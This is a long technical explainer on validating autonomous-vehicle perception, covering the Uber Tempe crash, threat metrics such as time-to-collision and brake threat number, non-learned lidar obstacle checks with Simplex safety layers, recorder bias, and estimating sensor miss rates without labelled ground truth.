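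Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each switch. Without that history, it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane like a car.

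A threat metric based on those predicted paths would have stayed at zero until about 1.5 seconds before the impact. By then the range-based value had been rising for four seconds, so comparing the two would have shown a large difference.

A simple BTN might not have saved her. The last column assumes that she is in the path, but 5.6 seconds before the impact she was still on the far side of the road. The same assumption gives the same 0.3 for anyone waiting at the kerb, so a car that relied on it would often brake unnecessarily in towns. A metric that counts only objects already in the lane jumps from zero to 0.9 when it is almost too late to stop. A better version would extrapolate her sideways movement from successive lidar measurements, which requires no classification. If she walked at a steady pace, this version would have predicted that she would be in the SUV's lane just as the SUV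 arrived.

BTN also depends on the available braking. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², and with that limit BTN passes 1 about 1.5 seconds before the impact. Tempe police estimated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. With that figure, BTN passes 1 about 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The system detected the emergency at that point. It then held off braking for one second, a delay its engineers had built in because they were worried about false alarms. After that second it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

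Someone with only the two threat values would know that something had gone badly wrong in the software, but not what. Detection worked, but classification, tracking and path prediction had all failed, and a hand-written braking rule made things worse. To tell these causes apart, they would need a log of what each stage passed to the next.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which did not operate while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, with ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. It started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, when BTN was above 0.9. In the cases without a collision, the SUV slowed enough for the pedestrian to walk out of its path. A BTN close to 1 therefore leaves more chance of avoiding a collision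 with someone crossing the road than with a stationary car.

### Errors that matter for driving

Most perception errors have no such consequences, but ordinary detection scores hardly distinguish them from the errors that do. Gamerdinger and colleagues point out that average precision, a standard score, covers all objects within a set range and ignores how fast they are moving. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example from KITTI, a public dataset of recorded driving. A detector finds five of nine objects, for a recall of 56 percent, and reports nothing that isn't there, for a precision of 100 percent. One of the objects it misses is a cyclist whom the car could well kill, so the paper's safety score for the scene is 0. *EPSM* (2025) likewise combines how necessary it was to detect an object with how severe a collision would be.

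Other scores measure how an error changes the car's plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced PKL, which runs a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how much the car's predicted positions differ over the next few seconds. A perfect detector scores 0 (*Object criticality for safer navigation*, 2024). *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to every entry in a public detection challenge and found that it was only somewhat correlated with average precision.

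*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes phantom objects close to the car that greatly change the costs the planner weighs but barely change its final plan. These objects have little effect on PKL, but they do affect a score based on the costs. A bigger problem for validation is that PKL's planner is a neural network, so it also has to be validated, even if the score is independent of the detector.

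Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, go back to the physics of braking. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment while perception was missing it. For a phantom, they multiply the average braking it would call for by the time it persists. One phantom stayed about 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. It never called for more than 1.6 m/s², which is gentle, but the score added up to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h of lost speed. (The highest score in the study is 200 m/s, faster than any car on the road, so the number is better for ranking phantoms than for predicting what a car would do.)

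They applied these scores to three perception systems on two public datasets, and 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen for a critical error. The scores also changed some rankings. On the nuScenes dataset, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantom cars would have caused a third less unnecessary braking in total. An engineer who only counted false detections would have picked the wrong system. On the other dataset, Argoverse 2, CenterPoint did worse on both measures.

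Errors above the thresholds also need checking, because the method first keeps any object that could physically reach the automated car, without considering lanes. About 90 percent of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were off the automated car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter geometric check kept 2 percent of missed objects, compared with 98 percent for the original, but it could discard real dangers that depend on someone changing course. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find failures worth examining, not to certify safety. The scores also require hand-labelled objects as ground truth, so they do not work on ordinary operational data.

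### From errors to crashes

A developer who knows how often perception fails still has to work out how often the car will crash. ISO 21448 includes a way to split the problem in two:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the triggering situation × probability of failure in that situation

The idea comes from Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. They consider a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road and has to stop for stationary obstacles. If there is fewer than one obstacle per 100 km, and the car's rate of failing to detect them in time is below one in 1,000, it will have fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If each of the two limits holds with 95 percent confidence, the collision limit holds with at least 90 percent confidence.

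In principle, threat metrics could supply both factors. For example, the triggering situations would be the moments when the independent BTN rises above 0.5, and the probability of failure would be the share of those moments in which the production BTN stays low.

The detector gets several chances to find each obstacle, but it may miss every time for the same reason. A grey box on grey asphalt, for example, may be hard to see in every camera frame. If the chance of a miss is one in ten in each of ten frames, the chance of missing the box in all ten can therefore still be one in ten. It would be one in 10 billion if the misses were independent. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the chance stays at one in ten, when they argue that a car is safe.

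The driving saved by the split depends on collecting the detector's samples somewhere other than the road, such as a test track, and on the detector performing there as it does on the road. For a target of one collision per million km at 90 percent confidence, a direct test takes at least 2.3 million km without a collision. Vaicenavicius and colleagues need about 26,500 km of road to count obstacles, plus 15,922 samples of the detector's performance, for an 80 percent chance of proving each factor, assuming both true values are half the permitted ones. With one obstacle per 2,000 km, a car would have to drive about 32 million km to collect those samples on the road.

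The method also works for phantoms. Betschinske and colleagues describe a version for emergency braking in which the first event is a false collision prediction and the second is the system braking in response. If one in 1,000 false predictions leads to braking, and the limit is one false braking per million km, the system may make at most one false prediction per 1,000 km. But engineers first have to establish the one-in-1,000 rate, and simulations showed that this takes additional test data.

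ISO 21448 uses a longer chain from hazardous behaviour to injury, with probabilities for exposure, controllability and severity. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that the standard's example covers only one hazardous behaviour, when several can lead to the same injury and their contributions must be added. The example also treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the car. An automated car that prefers highways spends more time behind trucks, so it is more likely to be hit by ice falling off one.

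Oboril and colleagues use the same kind of product to estimate the mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision with severe or fatal injuries. They multiply the rate of severe perception misses by the share of driving time in which a miss would cause a collision. For following another car on a German highway, they take that share from the HighD recordings. They count any time behind a braking vehicle, and time behind other vehicles when TTC is below 5 seconds. The share is 30.8 percent at 80 to 100 km/h, 17.6 percent at 100 to 130 km/h and 11.5 percent above that. Weighted by how much time cars spend at each speed, this gives

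0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 0.199

so about one severe miss in five leads to a collision. Human drivers on German highways average one such collision per 130,000 hours. For a target of one per million hours, perception may have one severe miss per 200,000 hours. To demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence and no misses would take 600,000 hours of driving, a fifth of the 3 million that the direct test requires. For all of those hours, somebody would have to know what was really on the road.

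The paper also runs the calculation in the other direction, using a research-grade lidar detector and 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset. The detector had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a separate miss gives 12.1 misses per hour and a collision about every 25 minutes. (The paper mistakenly prints 12.1 per second.) Counting three misses instead gives a collision every 2.3 hours, so the counting method can change the estimate more than fivefold. Oboril and colleagues present the example only as an illustration, and neither figure is much of a guide to a real robotaxi, which has several kinds of sensor and far better software.

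A more serious weakness is the assumption that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. Suppose it rains during a tenth of all driving, and that rain makes misses ten times as frequent and dangerous situations twice as frequent. The true collision rate is then 39 percent higher than the rate calculated by multiplying the overall averages. The model can account for this with separate branches for wet and dry roads, if there is enough data for each.

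Popov and colleagues, who include Oboril and Buerkle, also model planning failures. If perception overlooks one hazard in 1,000, at least briefly, and the planner is perfect, their model puts the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours of driving at about 0.1 percent. If perception is perfect and the planner fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour during hazards, the probability is 1.2 percent. They conclude that safety is very sensitive to the planner. That may be true, but the two failure rates are hard to compare because one is a probability per hazard and the other a rate per hour. They also acknowledge that some of the model's accident rates might be impossible to measure accurately, so they try a range of values.

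Developers can also use such estimates to decide how a car should drive. *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos et al., 2022) combines statistical limits on how often a dangerous event occurs and how often perception fails to derive the highest speed at which the safety claim still holds. A car with little supporting data has to drive slowly, and may go faster if further field data show that its perception is reliable enough.

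## Which measurements can feed a threat metric without a learned component?

To calculate an independent BTN for a car approaching a stationary vehicle, an engineer needs the car's own speed, the gap to the other vehicle, how fast the gap is closing, and evidence that the vehicle is in the car's path. Every modern car measures its own speed without a neural network. The other three inputs require measuring something outside the car, and production software usually gets them from learned components.

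The table lists the main alternatives. The errors are rough, since they vary with the sensor and the conditions.

| Source | Measures | Typical error | Cannot see | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed, inertial sensors | The car's own motion | A percent or two of speed | Anything outside the car | All modern cars |
| Radar, conventional processing | Distance, closing speed | Tenths of a metre, about 0.1 m/s | Most sideways motion, exact outlines | Most new cars |
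| Lidar, points grouped by geometry | Distance to surfaces | A few centimetres | Objects in thick fog, some shiny or dark surfaces | Robotaxis, test vehicles, a minority of customer cars |
| Satellite positioning on both vehicles | Position and speed of both | About 1 cm with corrections | Anyone without a receiver | Test vehicles |
| Roadside sensors | Paths through one place | Depends on sensor and tracking | Anything out of range or hidden | Some junctions |
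| Collision records | That a crash happened, and how hard | Light impacts may not register | Near-collisions | Most new cars, police files |

Every car can log hard braking, but it measures the response to a perceived danger, whether or not the danger is real. A threat metric based on hard braking records a car that brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, but not one that fails to detect a stationary vehicle and so does not brake.

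Radar measures closing speed directly, from the change in the echo's frequency. Only motion towards or away from the sensor changes the frequency, so radar barely detects a pedestrian's sideways movement. Radar also produces ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there. *A Multi-Vehicle Dataset with Camera, LiDAR, and Radar Sensors* (Berthold, Forkel and Maehlisch, 2026) describes a delivery van with a plastic box that lets some of the radar waves through. The waves bounce around inside the box and return late, so the radar reports ghosts well behind the van. Those ghosts would hardly affect BTN, because the van is closer, but an echo from a bridge could affect it.

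Satellite positioning is the most accurate option. Ordinary receivers can be off by metres, but corrections from a nearby reference station can reduce the error to centimetres. Berthold and colleagues fitted eight vehicles with receivers that use these corrections, combined with inertial sensors. The manufacturer states an accuracy of 1 cm and 0.03 degrees under perfect conditions. The method cannot locate road users without a receiver, so it is unsuitable for ordinary traffic.

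Roadside cameras and lidar can record everyone who passes through a junction. Salah and colleagues say a standard roadside lidar has a range of up to about 100 metres, and less in heavy rain, fog or snow. They warn that a system can do well on detection benchmarks and still produce paths too unstable for threat metrics, for instance because it swaps two road users' identities or its clock drifts. A clock error of 0.1 seconds shifts the recorded position of a car travelling at 15 m/s by 1.5 metres. The detectors they describe are mostly neural networks. A threat metric based on such a network could still be independent of the car's perception, but somebody would have to validate that network too.

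Collision records measure harm directly, but they can miss some of the worst cases. When a 1,800 kg car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h, the car loses only about 1.5 km/h, so a crash recorder that triggers only on a large jolt may save nothing.

### A lidar check with a proof

Lidar offers the best-documented way to find obstacles without a neural network. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) works out when an existing algorithm, Depth Clustering, is certain to detect an obstacle.

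A spinning lidar has a stack of lasers, each tilted at a slightly different angle. In any one direction they produce a column of points, which starts on the road near the car and runs up whatever stands further away. The algorithm assumes that the lowest point is on the road. It then works its way up the column and calculates the slope from each point to the next:

slope angle = arctan(change in height / change in horizontal distance)

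The angle is close to zero on a flat road and close to 90 degrees on an upright surface. When the angle changes by more than 10 degrees from one step to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point and every point above it as obstacles.

For example, suppose a lidar is 2.18 metres above the road, as in Waymo's public dataset, and a large box is 30 metres ahead. A laser tilted 4.3 degrees downwards hits the road at 29 metres. The next laser up, at 4.0 degrees, hits the box 9 cm above the ground. The line between these two points slopes at only 5 degrees, so the algorithm still treats it as road. The third laser, at 3.7 degrees, hits the box at 24 cm. The line between the two points on the box is vertical, 85 degrees steeper than the previous line, so the algorithm marks an obstacle.

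The proof generalises this example. If two neighbouring lasers hit an upright obstacle, the slope goes from zero to some angle and then to 90 degrees. At least one of those jumps must be 45 degrees or more, which is far above the threshold. The algorithm therefore always detects an upright obstacle tall enough for two lasers to hit. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to tilted surfaces, sloping roads, obstacles with a gap underneath and errors in the measured range. For Waymo's lidar, the height needed to guarantee detection stays below half a metre at distances up to 75 metres.

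The algorithm does not classify obstacles, so it avoids the kind of failure seen in Tempe, where Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. But its guarantee holds only if every laser pulse that hits something within range returns strongly enough to register, which fails in fog or smoke and on some very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must also be at least about 18 cm wide at 75 metres, or it could fit between two measurements. Finally, at least one laser must hit the road in front of the obstacle, which excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres unless the car has extra sensors lower down.

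Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. The labels contained 98,224 obstacles, counting the same vehicle again in each frame. The algorithm found 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that were beyond the minimum distance and could have collided with the car before it stopped. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses, attributing 153 to labels that were too large or out of place and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split in two.

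Zero misses in 7,565 is a good result for a method that involves no training, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Successive frames show much the same scene, and the people who judged the doubtful cases were testing their own proposal. They also checked only for missed obstacles, not false ones. A detection counted as correct even if it overstated the distance by as much as 10 cm plus 5 percent, or 2.35 metres at 45 metres.

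### Braking when the network misses something

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a safety layer around the algorithm. The layer compares the obstacles detected by lidar with the object list from learned perception while the car is driving. If the list leaves out an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the layer brakes. The name comes from Simplex, an older design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one.

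The guarantee comes with a speed limit. Let a be the car's braking, L the delay before it starts, and D the distance at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. The highest safe speed v is the solution of

v·L + v² / (2a) = D

With braking of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 75 cm tall, the limit in the simulation was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. Working backwards, D was only 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres. It had 32 lasers spread over 41 degrees, so at 21 metres neighbouring beams were already half a metre apart. (The delay is optimistic. The slowest processing times in the paper add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit by about 0.3 m/s.)

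Bansal and colleagues simulated 2,400 approaches to a stationary vehicle, at 5 to 40 m/s and from 10 to 100 metres away. In a third of the tests, they deleted the vehicle from the learned perception's output. Below the speed limit, the car with the safety layer crashed only when braking from the first moment could not have prevented it. Above the limit, it crashed more often than a car that braked from the first moment.

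Weather reduces the safe speed further. The paper's rule of thumb cuts the lidar's range to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog, so a range of 75 metres would shrink to 75 centimetres in dense fog. That is probably too pessimistic, because the rule doesn't account for reflected light spreading out with distance even in clear air. Still, a car relying on this guarantee would have to slow down a lot in fog.

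The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. A stationary obstacle approaches at the car's own speed, so calculating BTN requires only the wheel speed and one lidar distance. Treating obstacles as stationary would not work in ordinary traffic. In the earlier example of a car 30 metres behind a slower one, it would raise BTN from 0.21 to 1.3, making an ordinary situation look like an unavoidable crash.

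Later work applied the idea to other machines. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses the same kind of lidar detection for air taxis. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested a safety monitor on a small rover with a camera and a lidar. They ran the monitor in a separate, protected part of the computer, so that a software fault or cyberattack on the neural networks would not disable it. This independence matters too, though a small rover is very different from a car at 64 km/h.

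### The lane problem

The 2022 safety layer did not use lane positions, so a vehicle parked nearby in the next lane could trigger an emergency stop. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, addressed this by feeding lane boundaries from a neural network into the safety layer. They simulated a car passing an obstacle in the next lane that its learned perception had missed. The car completed one run in ten with the older design and seven in ten with the lane boundaries, with no collisions in either case.

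The car drives better as a result, but its safety check now depends on a learned component. If the network assigns an obstacle to the wrong lane, the safety layer may just release the accelerator instead of braking. A BTN that considers only obstacles in the car's own lane would have the same weakness.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the safety layer may use a learned output if that output neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. They say lane detection meets this condition. A learned preprocessing step that feeds the detector does not, because one fault could cause errors in both the detector and the check. They leave outputs that depend on the detector for future work.

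The argument holds when only the obstacle detector fails. If lane detection fails too, the accident risk can be much higher than with the older design. Suppose that a lane error alone causes an accident 10 percent of the time, that a missed obstacle does so 90 percent of the time when nothing intervenes, and that a lane error causes the safety layer to fail half the time. When both errors occur, the paper's formulas give an accident probability of 10 percent for the older design and 50.5 percent for the new one. The paper calls the added risk marginal and excludes such double failures from the guarantee. But in its main experiment, a single end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produces both the lanes and the objects, so double failures may not be rare.

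### Networks that forecast the metric

Some monitors use a neural network to produce the threat value itself. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, tried this on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, and the safety metric is its distance from the centreline minus 5 metres. Satellite positioning can measure that distance without a learned component.

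Their forecaster predicts a range of future values for the metric from its recent values, the learned component's recent outputs and conditions such as the angle of the sun. It raises an alarm based on the unsafe end of that range. Sharifi and colleagues compared four types of network, also using a lane-keeping car, and found that the Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately.

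The forecaster is useful on board because it can warn of a violation before it happens and doesn't need access to the inside of the learned component, which often comes from a supplier. It is much weaker evidence for validation than the lidar check. Because it learned from simulations, it would itself have to be shown to work on real runways, which is the same kind of problem as validating the component it monitors. Analyzing recorded data doesn't require a forecast, because the aircraft's later positions are already in the log.

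### Other ways learning gets back in

A threat metric with no neural network in its formula still needs a method for choosing which object to apply it to. On a straight road, the nearest obstacle within the car's width is usually the right choice. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, the road curves about 5 metres to the side over the next 45 metres, so an object straight ahead may be in another lane or off the road. Production software often chooses the object using learned lanes or predicted paths. An engineer can instead estimate the car's path without learning, from the steering angle and the car's rate of turn, as long as the bend continues at the same radius. With recorded data, the engineer can use the path that the car went on to drive.

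Tracking can also mix learned and non-learned data. The racing software in *HALO* (2025) detects opponents by grouping lidar points, running a neural network and using radar, then combines all three sets of detections in one tracking filter. The filter's position and speed estimates therefore depend on the network, even though the grouped lidar points and the radar detections don't. To compute a TTC that is independent of the network, an engineer would have to log those two sets of detections before they enter the filter and track them separately.

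Clutter filters have a similar effect. A filter that removes echoes from stationary objects to prevent phantom braking at bridges may also remove a parked truck. If a network decides which echoes to keep, the threat metric depends on that network. A fixed rule avoids this dependence, but if production perception uses the same rule, the metric and the perception system will miss the same truck. *Perception Simplex* lists four fatal crashes with official investigation reports. In three of them, a driver-assistance system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in the car's path, though Bansal and colleagues note that the missed detection did not necessarily cause the crash.

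A learned component can also enter a threat metric through the labels. Companies use neural networks to label recordings because labelling by hand is slow and expensive. If the labelling network learned from the same data as production perception, both may miss the same electric scooter, and a distance taken from those labels would not reveal the error.

### What the recorder leaves out

Customer cars produce far more data than they can upload, so they often save only short clips when a trigger fires. If the trigger depends on production perception, the clips will leave out the failures that matter most. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 dangerous approaches to stationary vehicles, and production perception misses the vehicle completely in 10 of them. If the recorder saves a clip only when the production BTN exceeds 0.5, engineers receive at most 990 clips, none of which contains a complete miss,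 and the miss rate appears to be zero.

In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, a master's thesis written with Volvo Buses, Gong and Wang (2026) examined triggered data from 123 events in which a bus's automatic emergency braking intervened. They classed an event as a false alarm if TTC was above a speed-dependent limit of 1.4 to 2.1 seconds, or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds. By this rule, 63 of the 123 were false alarms.

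The rule about the driver is questionable because emergency braking exists for drivers who fail to brake. That rule alone accounts for 21 of the 63 false alarms. Only 57 of the 123 events had a valid TTC. To calculate it, the software first matched radar and camera objects, judged their lanes and selected one target, so several of the routes described above could affect the result. Because every event began with the system braking, the data can be used to identify unnecessary braking but not failures to brake.

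A trigger based on raw lidar or radar would save clips even when the production perception system reports nothing. Random clips avoid the bias altogether but are inefficient, because a random 1 percent of the driving would contain, on average, only 0.1 of the 10 misses in the example.

### How measurement errors reach TTC and BTN

An error of 5 percent in the gap or the closing speed changes TTC by about 5 percent. BTN depends on the square of the closing speed, so a 5 percent error in that speed changes BTN by about 10 percent. The next table, which assumes available braking of 8 m/s², shows the effect of a sensor reading the gap 2 metres too long, the closing speed 1 m/s too low, or both.

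| True situation | Correct TTC and BTN | Gap 2 m too long | Speed 1 m/s too low | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m, closing at 25 m/s | 1.80 s, 0.87 | 1.88 s, 0.83 | 1.88 s, 0.80 | 1.96 s, 0.77 |
| 30 m, closing at 10 m/s | 3.00 s, 0.21 | 3.20 s, 0.20 | 3.33 s, 0.17 | 3.56 s, 0.16 |
| 10 m, closing at 1 m/s | 10 s, 0.01 | 12 s, 0.01 | Infinite, 0 | Infinite, 0 |

When the gap closes slowly, TTC is very sensitive to the speed error, while BTN hardly changes. In the most dangerous case, the two errors together lower BTN by 0.10. This reduction would not matter if production perception had missed the vehicle entirely, because an engineer would be comparing 0.77 with zero. But if the two BTN values differ by only 0.1, measurement error may explain the difference rather than a fault in the network.

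Closing speed is often harder to measure than distance. Most lidars measure only distance, so the software has to calculate speed from successive scans. Bansal and colleagues cite a range error of up to 2 cm for one common lidar. With scans 0.1 seconds apart, two such errors in opposite directions produce a speed error of 0.4 m/s. Calculating acceleration takes three scans, and the error can reach 8 m/s², as large as the deceleration from full braking. The version of TTC that includes acceleration is therefore useless with raw lidar distances.

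A Kalman filter reduces this noise by combining each measurement with a prediction from a simple model of motion. It needs no training, but it can lag when a vehicle suddenly brakes. On recorded data, a smoother can also use later measurements, as Gong and Wang do.

Random errors also tend to inflate the count of dangerous events, because mild events are much more common than serious ones. Suppose 1,000 events have a true BTN between 0.4 and 0.5, another 100 have a true BTN between 0.5 and 0.6, and measurement error pushes a tenth of each group across 0.5. Then 100 events move up and 10 move down, so the engineer counts 190 events above 0.5 instead of the true 100.

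### Checking the metric against a reference

These errors depend on the sensors and the filtering, so it makes sense to compare an estimated TTC with a more accurate one. Gong and Wang report that their estimate matched a reference supplied by a colleague at the company. If that reference used the same radar and camera signals, the match suggests that the calculation is correct, but not that the measurements are accurate.

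Satellite positioning on both vehicles allows a stronger test, but few public datasets include it. According to a comparison by Berthold and colleagues, KITTI and nuScenes provide reference motion data only for the car carrying the sensors, and Waymo's dataset and Argoverse 2 provide none. An earlier dataset has such data for other vehicles, but its only sensor is radar.

Their own dataset has seven target vehicles and a sensor car with lidar, radar and cameras. An engineer could calculate TTC from the lidar or radar and compare it with TTC from the satellite positions, which arrive 100 times a second. If each position is accurate to 1 cm, the calculated gap between two vehicles is off by at most 2 cm, or less than 0.1 percent at 30 metres. About 50 minutes of the recordings include several vehicles at once, some at junctions where cars appear suddenly from behind obstacles. All the recordings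 were made on a test site with vehicles as the only targets, so they can show how large a sensor's errors are for cars and vans, but not how it performs on pedestrians or how often large errors occur in real traffic.

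## Can two imperfect perception systems validate each other without labelled truth?

In ordinary traffic, other road users carry no satellite receivers and nobody labels the recordings. An engineer has only the object list from production perception and the list from a separate check, such as the geometric lidar method described earlier, and both contain mistakes. With a few assumptions, the engineer can use the disagreements between the two lists to estimate how often each one misses an object.

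Call each source of object reports a channel. Suppose that both channels report 9,890 objects, the learned channel alone reports another 100, and the check alone reports another 10. Assume for now that every reported object is real. The check found 9,900 objects, and the learned channel missed 10 of them, so its estimated miss rate is

10 / 9,900 = 0.10 percent

By the same reasoning, the check missed 100 of the 9,990 objects that the learned channel found, or 1.0 percent. If the channels fail independently, the expected number of objects that both missed is about 100 × 10 / 9,890 = 0.1, so there were probably none. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate fish populations. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

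Now suppose that both channels also missed 20 pedestrians in dark clothing. The three counts and the estimate stay the same, but the learned channel has actually missed 30 of 10,020 objects, or 0.30 percent, which is three times the estimate.

Any positive dependence has this effect. If c is the check's miss rate, then

true miss rate = (1 − c) × miss rate among objects the check found + c × miss rate among objects the check missed

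The estimate uses only the learned channel's miss rate among objects the check found, here 0.10 percent. The learned channel missed 20 of the 120 objects that the check missed, or 17 percent. The estimate is too low when objects that are hard for one channel are also hard for the other, and too high, which is the safer error, when each channel is strong where the other is weak.

False detections by the check can also inflate the learned channel's estimated miss rate. If 8 of the 10 objects that only the check reported were echoes from bridges, the learned channel missed just 2 real objects, and its estimated miss rate drops to 0.02 percent.

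### Adding more sensors

Platanios (2015), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, showed that unlabelled data can reveal the exact error rates of several classifiers if their errors are independent. For three channels, the algebra is short. Suppose each channel reports at every moment whether there is an object in a fixed area ahead, and that it is wrong with probability e₁, e₂ or e₃. Two channels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a₁₂ satisfies

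2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

The three possible pairs give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first channel is

1 − 2e₁ = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)]

If channels 1 and 2 agree 97.04 percent of the time, 1 and 3 agree 96.06 percent, and 2 and 3 agree 95.12 percent, we can calculate their respective error rates as 1, 2 and 3 percent without knowing what was actually on the road.

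If a shared fault also makes all three channels wrong together 1 percent of the time, the agreement rates go up slightly because the channels agree in those moments. The formula still gives an error rate of about 1 percent for the first channel, although the true rate has doubled to 2 percent.

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, developed a fuller version for car sensors. The paper's subtitle asks "Does One Need a Reference Truth?" A German overview from the year before, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), sets out the model. At each moment, an area near the car either contains an object or doesn't, and this true state is hidden. Each sensor has one probability of detecting a real object and another of reporting an object that isn't there.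 With n sensors there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of reports, and the probability of each pattern is

P(pattern) = P(object) × P(pattern if object) + P(no object) × P(pattern if no object)

A Bayesian fit then looks for the values that best explain how often each pattern occurred.

The detection patterns of two sensors are not enough to determine their error rates, even if their errors are independent. Two sensors produce four patterns, which give three separate frequencies because the four shares must add up to 1. The five unknowns are the probability of an object, two detection probabilities and two false alarm probabilities, so many combinations fit the data equally well. Three sensors give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, so a solution is possible, but no information is left to test whether the errors are independent. Five sensors give 31 frequencies for 11 unknowns, which leaves room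 for extra parameters that describe dependence.

Someone still has to choose the form of that dependence, and two choices may fit the patterns about equally well while implying different miss rates. On synthetic data, Berk and colleagues recovered the correct reliabilities when they used an adequate model of the dependence. They say the main challenge is checking whether the model is adequate without a reference truth. This suggests that you don't need a reference truth if you already know how the sensors fail together.

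Tests on real data have had mixed results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared the estimates for five sensors with labels made by people and a high-resolution lidar. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match exactly. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, tried the approach on Waymo's public dataset. Their estimates could come close to the true reliabilities but were not robust to changes in the parameters. This is a serious problem in practice because an engineer without labels cannot tell which parameters gave the close estimate. The method might still reveal that a sensor is ten times worse than its supplier promised.

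### The price of a small correlation

The correlation ρ between two channels' misses is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same objects. If each channel misses an object with probability p, both miss it with probability

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

For two channels that each miss 1 object in 1,000, this gives:

| Correlation | Chance that one misses an object the other missed | Joint misses per million objects |
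|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 101 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 251 |
| 0.58 | 58% | 580 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, negligible in most fields, makes joint misses eleven times as frequent here as independence would imply. The relative increase is larger for better channels. If each one misses only 1 object in 100,000, the same correlation makes joint misses about 1,000 times as frequent.

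Such correlations arise easily from common-cause failures, in which one cause makes two separate systems fail together. Suppose 0.5 percent of the objects a car meets are in fog, and each channel misses 1 in 10 of them. Outside fog, each misses about 1 in 2,000, so the overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000. Even if the channels fail independently within fog and outside it, both miss the same object about 50 times per million objects, instead of the 1 expected if their misses were independent overall. The correlation between their misses is only 0.05. An engineer who analyses foggy and clear driving separately gets the right answer, but this requires someone to have identified fog as a relevant condition and recorded when it was present.

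Besides weather, a low sun, a dirty windscreen, a surface that reflects badly, a wrong clock or a shared error in the training labels can have the same effect. Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues (2024) simulated redundant systems with several kinds of dependence, including common causes that affect all components or random groups of them, and found that dependence reduces reliability.

### Three sensors and a vote

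Engineers often combine sensors by voting. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the car accepts an object only if at least two sensors report it. It therefore misses a real object only when at least two sensors miss it, and accepts a nonexistent one only when at least two sensors report the same false object. Accepting any object reported by a single sensor would lower the miss rate, but the car would then accept every false detection.

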